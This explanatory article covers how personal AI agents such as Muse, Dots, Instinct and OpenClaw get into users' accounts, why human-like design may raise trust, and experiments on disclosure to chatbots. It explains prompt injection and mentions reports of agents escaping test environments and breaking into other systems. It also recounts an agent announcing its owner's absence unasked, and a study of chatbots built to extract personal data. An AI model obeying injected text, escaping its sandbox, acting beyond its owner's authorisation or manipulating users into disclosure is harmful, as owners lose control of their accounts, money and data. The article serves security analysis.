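# Human-like personal AI agents and the security of the passwords, data and money people give them

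## What personal agents are and how they get into a user's accounts

A personal agent is AI software that acts for one person across that person's accounts, often while the person is busy with something else. It might answer email, move a dentist's appointment, book a flight or buy groceries. Muse from Meta, Dots from OpenAI and Instinct from a startup of the same name drew wide attention in the autumn of 2026. OpenClaw, a free program that enthusiasts ran on their own computers, came before them. These products can do little without access to their owners' accounts, which owners provide by typing in passwords, approving connections to their inboxes and registering payment cards.

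### How an agent differs from a chatbot

In *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, Bhatia (2026), who used Instinct, explained the difference between a chatbot and an agent through email. A chatbot drafts the message, while an agent finds the relevant information, writes the message and sends it. Both can run on the same language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. An agent also has tools and a memory that feeds into its actions, and it can work in the background and act without being prompted.

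A tool is ordinary software that the model can operate, such as a web browser, a mailbox search or a payment form. The model writes a request that names the tool and the inputs. A surrounding program runs the tool and returns the result as text. The model then writes its next request, and so on until the job ends. OpenClaw's tools are called "skills". Goldman (2026), in *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents*, likens them to apps, except that the agent decides when to use one and how to chain several together.

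Many chatbots also keep notes about their users, but an agent uses its notes when it acts for them. In an example from Meta's launch statement for Muse, the agent recalls friends' dietary restrictions before it sends invitations to a dinner party. Muse also keeps working after the owner closes the app, and it messages the owner when something changes or when it needs approval. At Dot's launch, Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that a Dot can also work unattended because it has its own computer and browser in the cloud.

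Unprompted action is the newest of these features. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a Dot that detects a $300 price drop on a television its owner bought a few weeks earlier, checks the store's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the owner approves. In *Dots opens up*, the journalist Ortiz (2026), a self-described sceptic about agents, only set up a Dot and soon began receiving notifications about things it had flagged. Background work and unprompted action matter most for security because the software may be using an account when its owner is not watching.

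### One request from start to finish

Suppose the owner of that television messages the agent, asking it to find out whether the set's price has dropped and to claim the difference. The details vary by product, but the process is roughly as follows.

1. The agent's software joins the message to the company's standing instructions, its stored notes about the owner and a list of the available tools. It passes all of this to the language model as text.
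2. The model requests a search of the owner's mailbox for the receipt. The software runs the search over a connection that the owner approved earlier, and adds the receipt to the text.
3. The model requests the store's web page. A browser in the company's data centre loads the page, and the current price and refund policy join the text too. The owner's words and the store's words now sit in one stream, which is the opening for prompt injection: text in material an agent reads that the agent takes for instructions.
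4. The refund form sits behind a login. The browser may still be signed in from an earlier visit, or the software may fill in a stored password. Failing both, the work stops until the owner logs in. Notebookcheck describes how OpenAI's cloud browser handles this: a separate model checks the page for signs of phishing, and the owner then gets a form for the username, the password and any two-factor code. What the owner types goes directly to the remote browser.
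5. The software holds the refund request and asks the owner to approve it. Meta's statement names sending an email and making a purchase as actions that wait in this way.
6. The owner approves, the browser submits the form, and the store's system records a refund claim under the owner's account. The agent reports the result in the message thread.

The store's records change only at the last step. By then the agent has read private mail and entered a shopping account. It can keep access to both after the job ends, because the mail connection stays in place until someone removes it and the browser may stay signed in.

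### Five ways into an account

A credential is anything that proves the right to use an account, such as a password, a one-time code, a session cookie or an access token. The kind of credential an agent holds determines whether the service can tell the agent from its owner, and how hard it is for the owner to end the agent's access.

The simplest way to give an agent access to an account is to share the password. The owner types it into a form or lets the agent use a password manager, an app that stores logins. Dots can now sign in to websites through ChatGPT's own Password Manager or through 1Password, according to Ortiz, and Meta promised 1Password support when it launched Muse. With this method, called credential sharing, the service records a login by the owner, perhaps from an unfamiliar machine, and has no separate entry for the agent. Many services also require a one-time code. Instinct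 can read such codes without help, according to a profile on a Chinese business site, 虎嗅网's *个人Agent公司Instinct完成10亿美元C轮融资，估值100亿美元* (2026). To end the access, the owner has to change the password and sign out any open sessions. Deleting the entry from the password manager prevents new logins but doesn't end open sessions.

Those open sessions also give an agent access to an account. After a successful login, a website gives the browser a session cookie, a string of characters that the browser sends with each later request so that the site doesn't have to ask for the password again. An agent whose browser holds a live cookie needs neither password nor code. For this reason Notebookcheck, reviewing OpenAI's login form, concluded that the problem was the remote browser staying signed in after the owner typed the password, not the password itself. To the service, the agent's clicks look like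 a continuation of the owner's visit. The access lasts until the cookie expires, which may take minutes or months, unless the owner signs out inside the agent's browser or uses the option many services offer to sign out of all devices.

A service can let an agent into an account by issuing it an access token. The owner starts the connection in the agent's app, which opens a page on the service's own website. The owner logs in there, so the agent's company never handles the password. A consent screen lists what the agent would be able to do, such as read mail or add calendar events. If the owner agrees, the service issues the token, a credential for that one program, and the agent attaches it to every request. The service's records show a named application working on the owner's behalf, and the service can refuse any request outside the list. This arrangement is called delegated access, and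 the owner can end it by removing the application from the service's page of connected apps, without changing the password. The protection depends on the owner reading the list, and OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* advises users to review the requested permissions before they approve.

A connector is a ready-made link to a particular service, which the agent's company builds with that service or on top of its public interface. According to Keverenge, Dots can use more than 4,000 apps through connectors. A connector usually relies on an access token, but it gives the model a fixed list of operations, such as searching messages or creating an event, and adds a second set of controls on the agent's side. For example, Muse lets the owner choose whether the agent may only read mail or may also send it.

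An agent's settings are easy to confuse with the permissions set at the connected service. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT's settings govern when it reads from a connected account or acts in it, and that they leave the provider's own permissions unchanged. An owner who switches a connector to read-only has therefore restricted the agent, but the underlying token may still allow sending. The service again receives the product's name with the request, and according to OpenAI it may also receive relevant parts of the conversation, stored memories, the user's IP address and device information. Disconnecting the app in the agent's settings ends the agent's use of it, but a careful owner will also check the service's own page for a leftover authorisation. In a workplace, the administrator may have set up the connection, and the employee may have to ask them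 to end it.

An agent has the broadest access when it controls the owner's whole computer, which is how many people ran OpenClaw. Jeff Malnick, who runs the developer and AI business at 1Password, told SD Times that OpenClaw can reach the file system, including any credentials stored there in plain text. For a software developer, those could include the keys to a company's cloud servers. An agent that can operate the owner's browser can also use every account where the owner is signed in. Its activity comes from the owner's usual machine and address, so it looks even less unusual to online services than a login from a data centre. This kind of access is also the hardest to revoke. Removing the program stops it from acting, but every password or key it has read still works until the owner replaces it. Malnick advises people who want to experiment anyway to use separate hardware and open new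 accounts for the agent.

Users can also give an agent access to their whole computer later, after it has started working for them. Voorhees, in *OpenAI's Dots*, found that a new Dot had only its own virtual Linux computer and asked for further access when tasks required it. The owner can then add a Mac, which the Dot can use while the ChatGPT app is open on that Mac.

The questions about passwords also apply to payment cards. Instinct uses the owner's bank card to complete purchases. Muse pays through Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe. Link hides the real card number and generates one that works only once, so the owner has nothing to cancel afterwards.

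### The products and their users

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), published on 17 July 2025, presented a version of ChatGPT that had most of the parts of a personal agent. It used its own computer and asked the user to log in when a site required it. Enthusiasm for personal agents came with OpenClaw, which Peter Steinberger released in late 2025 as ClawdBot. People gave it instructions through WhatsApp or Signal. By 12 February 2026, Goldman was reporting both a devoted following and warnings from security researchers. SD Times counted more than 180,000 stars for it on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A star is more like a bookmark than an installation, so the count measures interest better than use.

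Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, in the United States on 8 September 2026. Users message it in a chat window that resembles a text thread, and they can name it, give it an avatar and adjust how it communicates, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*. The basic version is free, and subscriptions cost $20 or $100 a month.

Instinct goes further in imitating a human assistant. It has a phone number, an email address and a cloud computer, and people text it, call it or forward mail to it instead of using an app. On 28 September the company announced $1 billion in new funding at a $10 billion valuation (Dotson, 2026, *Everyday personal AI assistant startup Instinct raises $1B at $10B valuation*). According to 虎嗅网, investors had valued it at $2.5 billion a month earlier, when new users still needed an invitation code.

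OpenAI unveiled Dots the next day, 29 September, as fuzzy coloured characters for owners to name. At first it offered them on its Pro tier and business plans. On 2 December it opened them to the $20-a-month Plus tier (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*) and to customers in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland.

The fullest user numbers are for Muse. By 1 October it had 5 million downloads and 3 million weekly users, according to *Meta’s Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users* (Hutchinson, 2026). The weekly figure counts people who gave the agent at least one prompt that week. Internal data behind The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* put that number above 3 million, and the number who used Muse in some way above 4 million. On 21 October Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more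 than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). This took a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

Setting up an account takes little commitment, and a company has an incentive to choose its largest number for an earnings call, so the other figures from that call are more informative. The Chinese financial newswire 财联社's *Meta财报带来惊喜* (2026) reports that about 25% of those 10 million people use Muse every day, and that more than a quarter of users have bought something through it, with an average order above $200. If that second share also applies to the 10 million, over 2.5 million people let new software spend their money within about six weeks of its release.

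The available figure for Instinct is a growth rate of 10 to 11% a day, which doubles the number of users in about a week. Purchases through it were running at more than $1 billion a year, roughly half of them for travel. 虎嗅网 adds that 80% of users stay once they have linked their core assets to the agent. This doesn't show that linking keeps them, because people who already meant to stay may link the most, but it does give a company a commercial reason to encourage linking.

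### The argument for narrower access

Personal agents act like human assistants and can use a person's accounts, a combination that was rare in earlier software. One argument for caution links these two features in four premises.

1. Human-like design raises trust. A name, a voice, an avatar, a memory or a warm tone leads people to treat software as a person, and they trust it more than they would trust the same software without those features.
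2. Trust produces excess access. People who trust an agent let it read and change more than its task needs.
3. Excess access can be turned to harm. An outsider may steer the agent through prompt injection, or the agent may take an action that its owner never authorised.
4. Narrower access and confirmation steps, points at which an action waits for the owner's approval, reduce that harm at a tolerable cost.

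The claims about trust could be wrong, but the rest of the argument does not depend on them. People may hand over an inbox because the agent needs it to do the job. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University, told Goldman that more access makes these systems both more interesting and more dangerous. That could explain why people grant access even if the agent has no friendly character. If it is the full explanation, limits on access are still worth having, but a plainer, more machine-like agent would be no safer. Voorhees, who named a Dot "Puck" after the sprite in *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, did grow comfortable letting it do more and more, and attributed this to the pacing of its permission requests.

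## What makes an agent seem like a trusted human assistant

The argument's first premise concerns human-like design, a set of choices a company makes about its product. Díaz, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI*, distinguish these choices from anthropomorphism, which is a user's perception of human qualities in something that isn't human. Either can occur without the other. People see a sad face in car headlights that nobody designed to look that way, and users may not see human qualities in a product carefully designed to seem human. A company can change only the design, so any attempt to weaken the effect has to start there.

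### The cues in current products

The most visible cues are the name and face that an owner can choose. *A Clippy marketing moment with Muse* (Sataua, 2026) describes Muse's mascot, Jolly, as fuzzy with rosy cheeks, and the characters for Dots as wearing berets, bow ties or glasses.

Owners talk to these agents in the same places where they talk to people. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) likens using Muse to messaging another person, and Muse works inside WhatsApp as well as in its own app. *OpenAI now lets you text your Dot agent* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that since 28 October owners have been able to text a Dot over iMessage and RCS, the messaging systems on most phones. Owners can also call a Dot to think something through aloud, according to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch announcement.

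The wording of an agent's messages also affects how human it seems. "I've moved your appointment" presents the program as someone who did something, unlike "Appointment moved". Díaz and colleagues list pronouns, small talk and expressions of emotion among the language cues. One content manager they interviewed found that ChatGPT's comma mistakes made it seem more human, because people make the same ones.

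Memory and unprompted help probably do the most to make an agent seem like a human assistant, and both can be produced by simple mechanisms. *Clawdbot's Capacity Is Less a Triumph of AI* (2026) explains that OpenClaw writes its conversations to a file and runs "heartbeats", scheduled checks of things like email and calendars. These make its persona feel more human and understanding. In *A sane but extremely bull case on OpenClaw (Clawdbot)*, Wang (2026), an enthusiastic user, describes an agent that checks new text messages every 15 minutes. If Wang has promised to review a document tomorrow, the agent adds the task to the calendar.

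An owner can skip the avatar without losing anything the agent can do, but memory and unprompted help depend on access. The calendar entry appears only because the agent can read Wang's texts. Access can therefore make an agent seem more human, which can in turn lead its owner to grant more access. Wang reports that every new permission made something useful possible, and that working with OpenClaw felt so much like having a real executive assistant that Wang wanted to give it more responsibility. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) similarly noted that the changes to the chatbot could increase both people's reliance on it and its access to their lives. This makes it harder to tell whether trust or access came first.

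These cues are separate from both competence and friendliness. A calendar program that never loses an appointment is competent, but people don't mistake it for a colleague. Clippy, the animated paperclip in Microsoft Office, had a friendly face but annoyed many of its users. A login form that shakes when someone enters the wrong password imitates a human gesture without any warmth.

Human-like design also differs from deceiving people about being an AI. Muse's owners know that they are messaging software, but the businesses it deals with may not. In *Does Meta’s Muse AI Agent try to pretend it’s human?*, Loosemore (2026) describes having a friend ask Muse for a household's bin collection dates, which Loosemore's own website provides. The site has interfaces meant for software, but Muse went through the ordinary pages as a person would and didn't declare itself an agent, so most website operators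 would have had to guess what was visiting.

### Why people respond to the cues

The older explanation, from *Computers Are Social Actors* (1994) by Clifford Nass and colleagues, is that people apply social rules to computers automatically, without believing that the machine is a person. In one of their experiments, experienced computer users worked through a tutoring session on a computer and then rated how well it had done. Those who entered their ratings on the same computer were kinder than those who used a different one, much as people soften criticism face to face. Díaz and colleagues summarise related work which found that people also return favours to computers and apply social stereotypes to them. They add that people have some habits specific to AI, so behaviour between humans is an imperfect guide to how people treat it.

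In *On Seeing Human* (2007), Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo argue that people more readily attribute a mind to something when it makes them think of humans, when they want to understand and predict it, and when they want company. They therefore expect some people to anthropomorphise more than others. Children, for example, should do it more than adults because they have had less experience of agents that aren't human-like.

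A personal agent works out of sight and sometimes does surprising things, so its owner is often left to work out why. Dash (2026), in *OpenClaw is a Security Nightmare Dressed Up as a Daydream*, describes giving OpenClaw access to a calendar, Slack and Gmail. The agent found a chat between Dash and a colleague about taking a break. It then marked Dash as out of office for all upcoming meetings and posted a notice in the company's absence channel. Dash remembered having given the agent the personality of a demon butler from an anime series, "and then it made sense." Dash was joking, but the example shows how easily people can explain an agent's behavior by its character instead of by a technical cause.

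The two theories suggest different remedies. If Nass was right, reminding owners that the agent is software will do little, because they already know. Díaz and colleagues cite evidence that people anthropomorphise even after an explicit explanation, and infer that digital literacy alone won't prevent it. If Epley and colleagues are right, giving owners a better way to predict what the agent will do could weaken the influence of its personality. Muse's record of what it has done and plans to do might help, if owners read it.

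### Designers' reasons and technology workers' worries

Companies mainly defend human-like design as easy to use. Meta wants billions of people to use Muse and promises "no learning curve", and almost everyone already knows how to text. OpenAI told Sataua it wanted approachable characters that didn't get in the way of work. Names and distinct looks help people tell agents apart in a shared workspace, and the animation shows when an agent is busy. Being able to identify agents and see when they are busy could also help with security, because an owner who sees the wrong agent working at the wrong time can ask why, though a plain label and a status light would also provide this information.

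Trust is also an aim. Meta's *4 principles for designing AI products* connects building trust with making new AI features feel familiar. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Lee's *Tech Companies Roll Out Cuddly Mascots to Ease AI Anxiety* (2026), said the mascots were meant to make assistants "a little more approachable, distinct and trustworthy". The branding consultant Allen Adamson said that friendly things are easier to trust and that people accept what they have named, according to InternetUA's *Милі персонажі від OpenAI, Meta та Anthropic* (2026).

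Some observers see the cuddly look as damage control. In *With Dots, OpenAI Wants You to Stop Being Afraid*, Wright (2026) interprets it as a response to reports that OpenAI's agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Ed Zitron, a public relations executive and critic of the industry, told Sataua that the mascots were "entirely marketing". Neither has inside knowledge of the decision, but the companies did have to overcome people's reluctance. In a Vogue Business survey that Sataua cites, 72% of respondents said they would not share card details.

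In October and November 2023, Díaz and colleagues held seven focus groups with 30 American technology workers, including engineers, product managers, designers and policy analysts. The participants worried that fluent, human-sounding answers hide errors. One said that an answer in a person's voice makes it easy to "just run with it". An engineer recalled a chatbot giving a faulty Linux command that would have been "horribly dangerous" to run, and found the human aspect misleading.

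The participants' concerns varied with their jobs. Policy workers made 27 of the 35 comments about abuse and fraud. Engineers, who usually design the tests, mostly treated human-likeness as a matter of model quality. Several participants had no clear guidelines to follow, and one asked how anyone could write them without defining what it is to be human.

A designer in the study questioned the ease-of-use defence. Research at the designer's company had found little demand for software that responds in a human-like way, as opposed to software that accepts human-like input. People may want to type an ordinary sentence without wanting a character to answer it. This is one company's research, relayed by one employee, and the focus groups took place before today's personal agents existed. Still, a persona may add little to the ease of use that a chat box provides, although product launches tend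 to present the two together.

A persona can also change what the agent does. OpenClaw includes its written personality in the model's instructions, whereas an avatar only changes what appears on screen. Wang considered the default personality, which is deliberately fun and chaotic, "unnecessarily risky".

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is the owner's attitude toward the agent. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), by Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, and divides that party's trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity. Software has no benevolence in the ordinary sense, and the nearest equivalent is whether an agent keeps serving its owner when someone else tries to direct it.

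A mascot can make people trust an agent more without making the agent any more trustworthy. Justin Joseph, who teaches public relations at Boston University, told Sataua that consumers may infer from a cute and friendly character that the agent itself is safe and trustworthy. They would conclude this before they had much experience of the agent's work.

*From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides experimental support for a link between human-likeness and trust. In the study, 60 people talked to a chatbot about subjects such as a stressful deadline or a nightmare, and could adjust its personality with eight sliders. Participants saw the agent as more human-like and reported greater trust. But gaining control over it might have raised their trust by itself. They had nothing at stake beyond the conversation, so the study can't show whether they would have given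 the chatbot a password. Other experiments measure what people actually disclose.

A careful owner can base trust on evidence. Wang asks OpenClaw for screenshots when trying a new workflow, and trusts it less with online forms because it sometimes gets lost in them. This works well for routine tasks, where the next booking will probably resemble the last. But success at routine tasks is much weaker evidence that an agent will withstand an attack, because it can make a hundred restaurant bookings without encountering a hostile web page, and an attacker will choose a situation it hasn't faced before.

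### The comparison with a human assistant

The idea of software as an assistant is much older than these products. Pattie Maes, a computer scientist, proposed the metaphor of the agent as a "personal assistant" in 1994, and Nicholas Negroponte of MIT's Media Lab spoke of a digital butler, as Azhar (2026) recalls in *Your agent, whose interests?*. The metaphor also supplies an argument for giving agents access:

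1. It is reasonable to give a human assistant the access that the work requires.
2. An agent does the same work.
3. So it is reasonable to give the agent the same access.

Wang makes this case from experience with a human assistant, who lives abroad and whom Wang has never met in person. She has Wang's credit card details, calendar and flight confirmations, and a document with the family's passport numbers. She could misuse the card, a thief could take her computer, or someone could impersonate Wang and persuade her to give information away. Wang trusts her partly because of their history and partly because she couldn't do the job otherwise: "the help and the risk are inseparable." An agent brings different risks, such as prompt injection, model errors and mistakes in its set-up. But anyone who employs an assistant has already accepted that delegation is risky, so it isn't enough to object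 that OpenClaw could in theory drain a bank account, which Wang admits. A critic has to show that the agent's risks are greater than a human assistant's or that its help is worth less.

Dash replies that the only difference is that a human can go to prison. An assistant in another country is unlikely to go to prison, but she still has a legal identity, an income to lose and a reputation with future clients, so she has reasons to behave well when nobody is checking. The agent has none of these, though the company that sells it does, and how much that helps the owner depends on liability rules.

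Dash's story also suggests that people are better than agents at noticing when something is odd. A colleague who saw a chat about taking a break would have asked before announcing an absence to the whole company. If a stranger emailed to ask for the family's passport numbers, most human assistants would call their employer, though some would fall for it. An agent may comply, because it is exposed to prompt injection. Dash observes that once an agent is on WhatsApp and reads email, any message becomes input to a system that holds credentials and files.

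The claim that an agent does the same work as a human assistant is better supported. UNU's *the lobster in the machine* quotes an early user who said that OpenClaw does everything a person could do with the computer it runs on. On routine jobs it may be more reliable than a person. Wang has more than 30 price alerts running, including one that checks photos of holiday rentals to make sure a pull-out bed isn't in the same room as another bed. Few human assistants would repeat that check every few hours, and the agent has no personal motive to misuse the credit card.

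However, an agent that does a human assistant's work can fail in different ways. A fraudster has to fool human assistants one at a time, but copies of an agent share much of their software, and often a model, so one flaw can affect all of them. An early version of OpenClaw didn't require a login for connections that seemed to come from its own machine, and Dash reports that a common server setup made outside connections look local. The developers quickly patched the flaw. A patch can fix every copy that installs it, which is an advantage over human assistants, but every owner with that setup is vulnerable until they install it.

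Comparing an agent to a human assistant supports giving it less access than some owners grant, even if it is as dependable as a good employee. Wang's agent can log in to the bank and read text messages, including one-time codes, but Wang lists neither among the things the human assistant has access to. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* has a section headed "Dots are an extension of you", and an extension of the owner would naturally use the owner's logins. An assistant is a separate person and can work from separate accounts. Dash, like Malnick of 1Password, recommends separate accounts for OpenClaw, including its own calendar and password-manager account.

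Wang's precautions also show that an agent can still be helpful when some of the risk is removed. The agent runs on its own machine, has no access to Wang's email and can't send a text message without approval. Even with those limits, Wang isn't sure about going back to a world without it.

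## Whether human-like design makes people hand over more

Wang's wish to give OpenClaw more responsibility could have come from its manner or from its usefulness. Experiments can separate the two because researchers can change an agent's manner without changing its abilities.

The results depend on what each study compares. Some studies compare a machine with a human being. Others compare a machine that has a name, a face or a voice with a plainer machine, and a few compare warm, sympathetic conversation with neutral conversation. Studies that compare machines with people bear only indirectly on the design of a personal agent, because a company can choose the agent's face and tone but can't make it human.

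### A human or a machine

People sometimes trust a machine with their money more than they trust a person. Sundar and Kim (2019), in *Machine Heuristic*, asked 160 people to find and buy a plane ticket through a chat agent. Some participants dealt with a human agent and others with a machine. After returning the flight details, the agent asked for credit card information. Those dealing with the machine said they were more willing to provide it.

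The machine heuristic is a rule of thumb that machines are more secure and trustworthy than humans. Sundar and Kim measured how strongly each participant believed this, using five statements about dealing with machines. Participants who firmly believed it had a much stronger preference for the machine. Whether the agent was human or machine made no difference to those who didn't believe it, according to Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information*. Sundar suggested there that people may assume machines don't gossip and have no criminal plans for their data. The people who run the machines may well have such plans, so Sundar presented the result as a warning about phishing too.

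The participants only stated an intention and didn't have to enter a card number. Sundar and Kim also couldn't randomly assign the belief, so firm believers may have differed from the others in other ways, such as being more comfortable with technology.

The result is compatible with the premise that human-like design raises trust, because the experiment compared a human with a machine rather than a human-like machine with a plain one. Someone who sets up a Dot knows that it is software, whatever its face looks like. The belief that machines are safe could raise trust in a fuzzy character and a plain tool equally, and the experiment can't show which of them people would give their card number to. The result does count against the simplest version of the premise, in which people trust something more the closer it comes to being human. If that were right, people should have been more willing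 to give their card number to the human travel agent.

*The Potential of Chatbots for Emotional Support and Promoting Mental Well-Being* cites an experiment by Lucas and colleagues that found a similar preference for machines. People shared more personal information with machine-operated agents than with human-operated ones. The paper links this kind of openness to a belief that a chatbot won't judge them. That belief explains why people share embarrassing information better than it explains why they share passwords, which few people are ashamed of.

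People may also confide in a chatbot both because it seems human and because it doesn't. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, interviewed 21 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support. One felt safer describing traumatic experiences to ChatGPT because it "isn't an actual person". Participants also mistook human-like empathy for human-like accountability, and seven assumed that American health privacy law protected their chats as it would a conversation with a therapist, though in most cases it doesn't. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the empathy caused this mistake. Some participants were also much more guarded about financial details than about their feelings, so people who confide in a chatbot may not be willing to give it a bank login.

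### A more human-like machine or a plainer one

*Trusting in Machines* (Schroeder and Schroeder, 2018) reports the experiment closest to a test of permissions. The researchers recruited 304 adults on a street corner outside a university on the American west coast and had them ask Cleverbot, a chatbot app, a few set questions on a phone. Participants were randomly assigned to talk or type, and to get the app's replies as speech or text. The researchers also presented the app as either male or female.

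They then explained that they hoped to turn Cleverbot into a virtual personal assistant, and gave participants a checklist of 12 things they might let it have. Seven were parts of the phone, such as email, contacts, calendar and location, and five were personal information, including a home address and a credit card number. Each item came with a reason the assistant would need it.

People who had talked ticked 6.45 items on average, and people who had typed ticked 5.53. The difference is about 0.3 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. Neither the app's own voice nor its gender made a difference.

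Perceived human-likeness doesn't explain the gap. Participants rated how intelligent, responsive and sophisticated Cleverbot seemed, and how much it seemed to have a mind of its own. These ratings didn't differ significantly between conditions. Participants who talked to it didn't report trusting it more either. Schroeder and Schroeder suspect that the act of speaking explains the gap, because in earlier experiments people made more indulgent choices when they spoke than when they pressed a button or pointed. They didn't test this explanation, and they mention others, such as feeling sociable or in control.

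Participants who said they trusted Cleverbot more also tended to give it more access. The correlation between stated trust and the number of items they ticked was 0.62, where 1 would be a perfect match. For perceived human-likeness the correlation was only 0.19, and no positive relationship remained once the researchers accounted for stated trust and other differences between participants. These figures fit the claim that trust leads to access better than the claim that human-likeness leads to trust. However, a person who is relaxed about privacy in general would score high on both trust and access, and ticking a box carried no risk. Cleverbot's synthetic voice may also have been too mechanical to make it seem human, a problem today's voices often don't have.

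The result still matters for personal agents because owners can call Instinct or a Dot. If speaking makes people more willing to give access, the risk comes from the phone call and would remain even if the company removed the agent's character.

The more recent *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) tested three parts of a chatbot's persona separately. In the experiment, 1,256 people, more than 90% of them American, consulted a chatbot about investing their savings. The experiment used every combination of a photograph of a person or a picture of a computer, the name "David" or "bot#156", and a friendly or machine-like style of communication.

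The communication style did the most to make the chatbot seem human, but its effect was small, at 0.29 points on a seven-point scale. The photograph added 0.20 points, which was borderline statistically significant, and the name had no measurable effect. No feature or combination of features significantly changed trust.

Reani and colleagues nevertheless conclude that anthropomorphism reduces perceived risk by increasing trust. They base this on participants' ratings, not on the features the researchers assigned. People who rated the chatbot as more human also rated it as more competent and better-intentioned, and those who thought it competent saw less risk in following its advice. But participants gave all these ratings after the same conversation, so someone who simply liked the chatbot could have rated it favourably on everything. Before the researchers took trust into account, people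 who found the chatbot more human saw slightly more risk in its advice.

Even if seeming human does cause trust, the persona would raise it by about 0.1 to 0.25 points on a seven-point scale, an effect small enough that even a study of this size could miss it. The fully human-like chatbot scored 0.57 points higher on human-likeness than the fully machine-like one, and each additional point was associated with about 0.2 points more trust in the chatbot's competence and 0.4 points more trust in its goodwill. This association was stronger among people who knew little about finance, so inexperienced users may be more susceptible than the average user. However, these results concern the risk of taking investment advice, and participants did not have to trust the chatbot with a password.

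Culture seems to matter as well. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States each talk to one of four versions of a chatbot. The most human-like version had a local first name, a human emoji, informal language, uneven response times and a warm manner. The least human-like had a robot emoji and kept to the facts. People rated the most human-like version 0.39 points higher for human-likeness on a five-point scale.

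The researchers measured trust with survey questions and with a game in which players' trust affected real payments. They found no general increase in trust, and the same design could raise it in one country and lower it in another. The conversations avoided sensitive subjects, so the study can't show what would have happened if the chatbot had asked for something valuable. Still, the results make it hard to defend a blanket claim that human-like design makes people more trusting.

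Studies have found that human-like design can make people disclose more or less. The literature review *Understanding Users’ Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Applications* describes an experiment by Rhim and colleagues in which people disclosed more to a humanised survey chatbot than to a plain one, and also gave it more answers that made them look good. Another review, *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life*, reports that combining visual and verbal human-like cues can increase disclosure. But in a counselling study summarised in *From robots to chatbots*, people disclosed less when the chatbot's interface had a visual cue, especially if the chatbot's personality was introverted. A face may bring back the fear of being judged that some people lose when they talk to a machine.

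### Warm or neutral conversation

The strongest evidence that an AI's manner affects disclosure comes from chatbots that researchers built to collect personal data. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, randomly assigned 502 people to 12 chatbots, which combined three language models with four sets of instructions:

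- The benign chatbot had ordinary instructions and no aim of collecting data.
- The direct chatbot openly asked for personal information in every exchange.
- The user-benefits chatbot dealt with the participant's request first and then asked for information.
- The reciprocal chatbot also helped and then asked, but in addition it sympathised, told short stories about other people's similar experiences, avoided judgement and promised confidentiality.

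Participants chatted about whatever they liked and knew only that the study concerned their experience of the chatbot. Software then counted the pieces of personal information in each conversation, using 103 categories. A researcher coded 60 of the conversations by hand and largely agreed with the software.

The benign chatbot collected almost nothing. The reciprocal chatbot collected significantly more. The direct and user-benefits chatbots collected the most, in similar amounts. A rough conversion of the published test statistics suggests that the instructions accounted for about 44% of the variation in participants' ranking by amount disclosed, and the choice of language model for about 3%.

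The reciprocal chatbot had an advantage because people noticed little wrong with it. They trusted it about as much as the benign one and found its questions about as relevant and justified. They saw significantly more privacy risk in the direct and user-benefits chatbots, and reported giving those chatbots more false and incomplete answers. Zhan and colleagues could confirm false information from 40 participants, mostly by checking conversations against the recruitment site's records. Of these participants, 33 had talked to the direct or user-benefits chatbot, four to the reciprocal one and three to the benign one.

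Participants' comments suggest two reasons, tone and relevance. One person wrote of the reciprocal chatbot, "I feel like I'm chatting with a friend on a messaging app", which is close to how Meta describes Muse. Nobody reported discomfort with the reciprocal chatbot, but discomfort appeared in about a third of the conversations with the direct chatbot and a fifth of those with the user-benefits one. The reciprocal chatbot's questions also followed from what the participant had just said, whereas someone who asked the user-benefits chatbot for advice about changing jobs expected questions about skills and got one about name and age.

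The comparison with the benign chatbot doesn't isolate the effect of warmth, because that chatbot rarely asked for personal data and people volunteer little unasked. The user-benefits chatbot is a better comparison because, like the reciprocal one, it helped before asking, and it asked about as often. It showed no sympathy, yet it collected more data. Warmth therefore didn't increase how much people disclosed, but it made the requests seem safer and the answers more truthful, though some of that effect may have come from the relevance of the questions.

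Talking to a chatbot may increase disclosure more than the chatbot's tone does. Zhan and colleagues also tested a form that people could fill in before the chat to get a more personalised experience. On the form, 24% of people disclosed something, compared with more than 90% of those who talked to the three data-seeking chatbots. The form was openly voluntary, which probably explains part of the gap.

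Trying to win users' sympathy can also fail. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* describes mixed results for chatbots that reveal things about themselves. One encouraged users to share deeper thoughts over time, but another's deep disclosures failed to create intimacy. A few of Zhan and colleagues' participants found the reciprocal chatbot's stories inauthentic, and one answered a question from the chatbot with "You're just an AI."

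People in this experiment mostly gave information that was not very sensitive, most often their age, hobbies and country, and much less often their income or health conditions. Each person had a single conversation on a university's system, and may have trusted the university. The owner of a personal agent may use it for months, which leaves more time to build rapport with it and to be disappointed by it.

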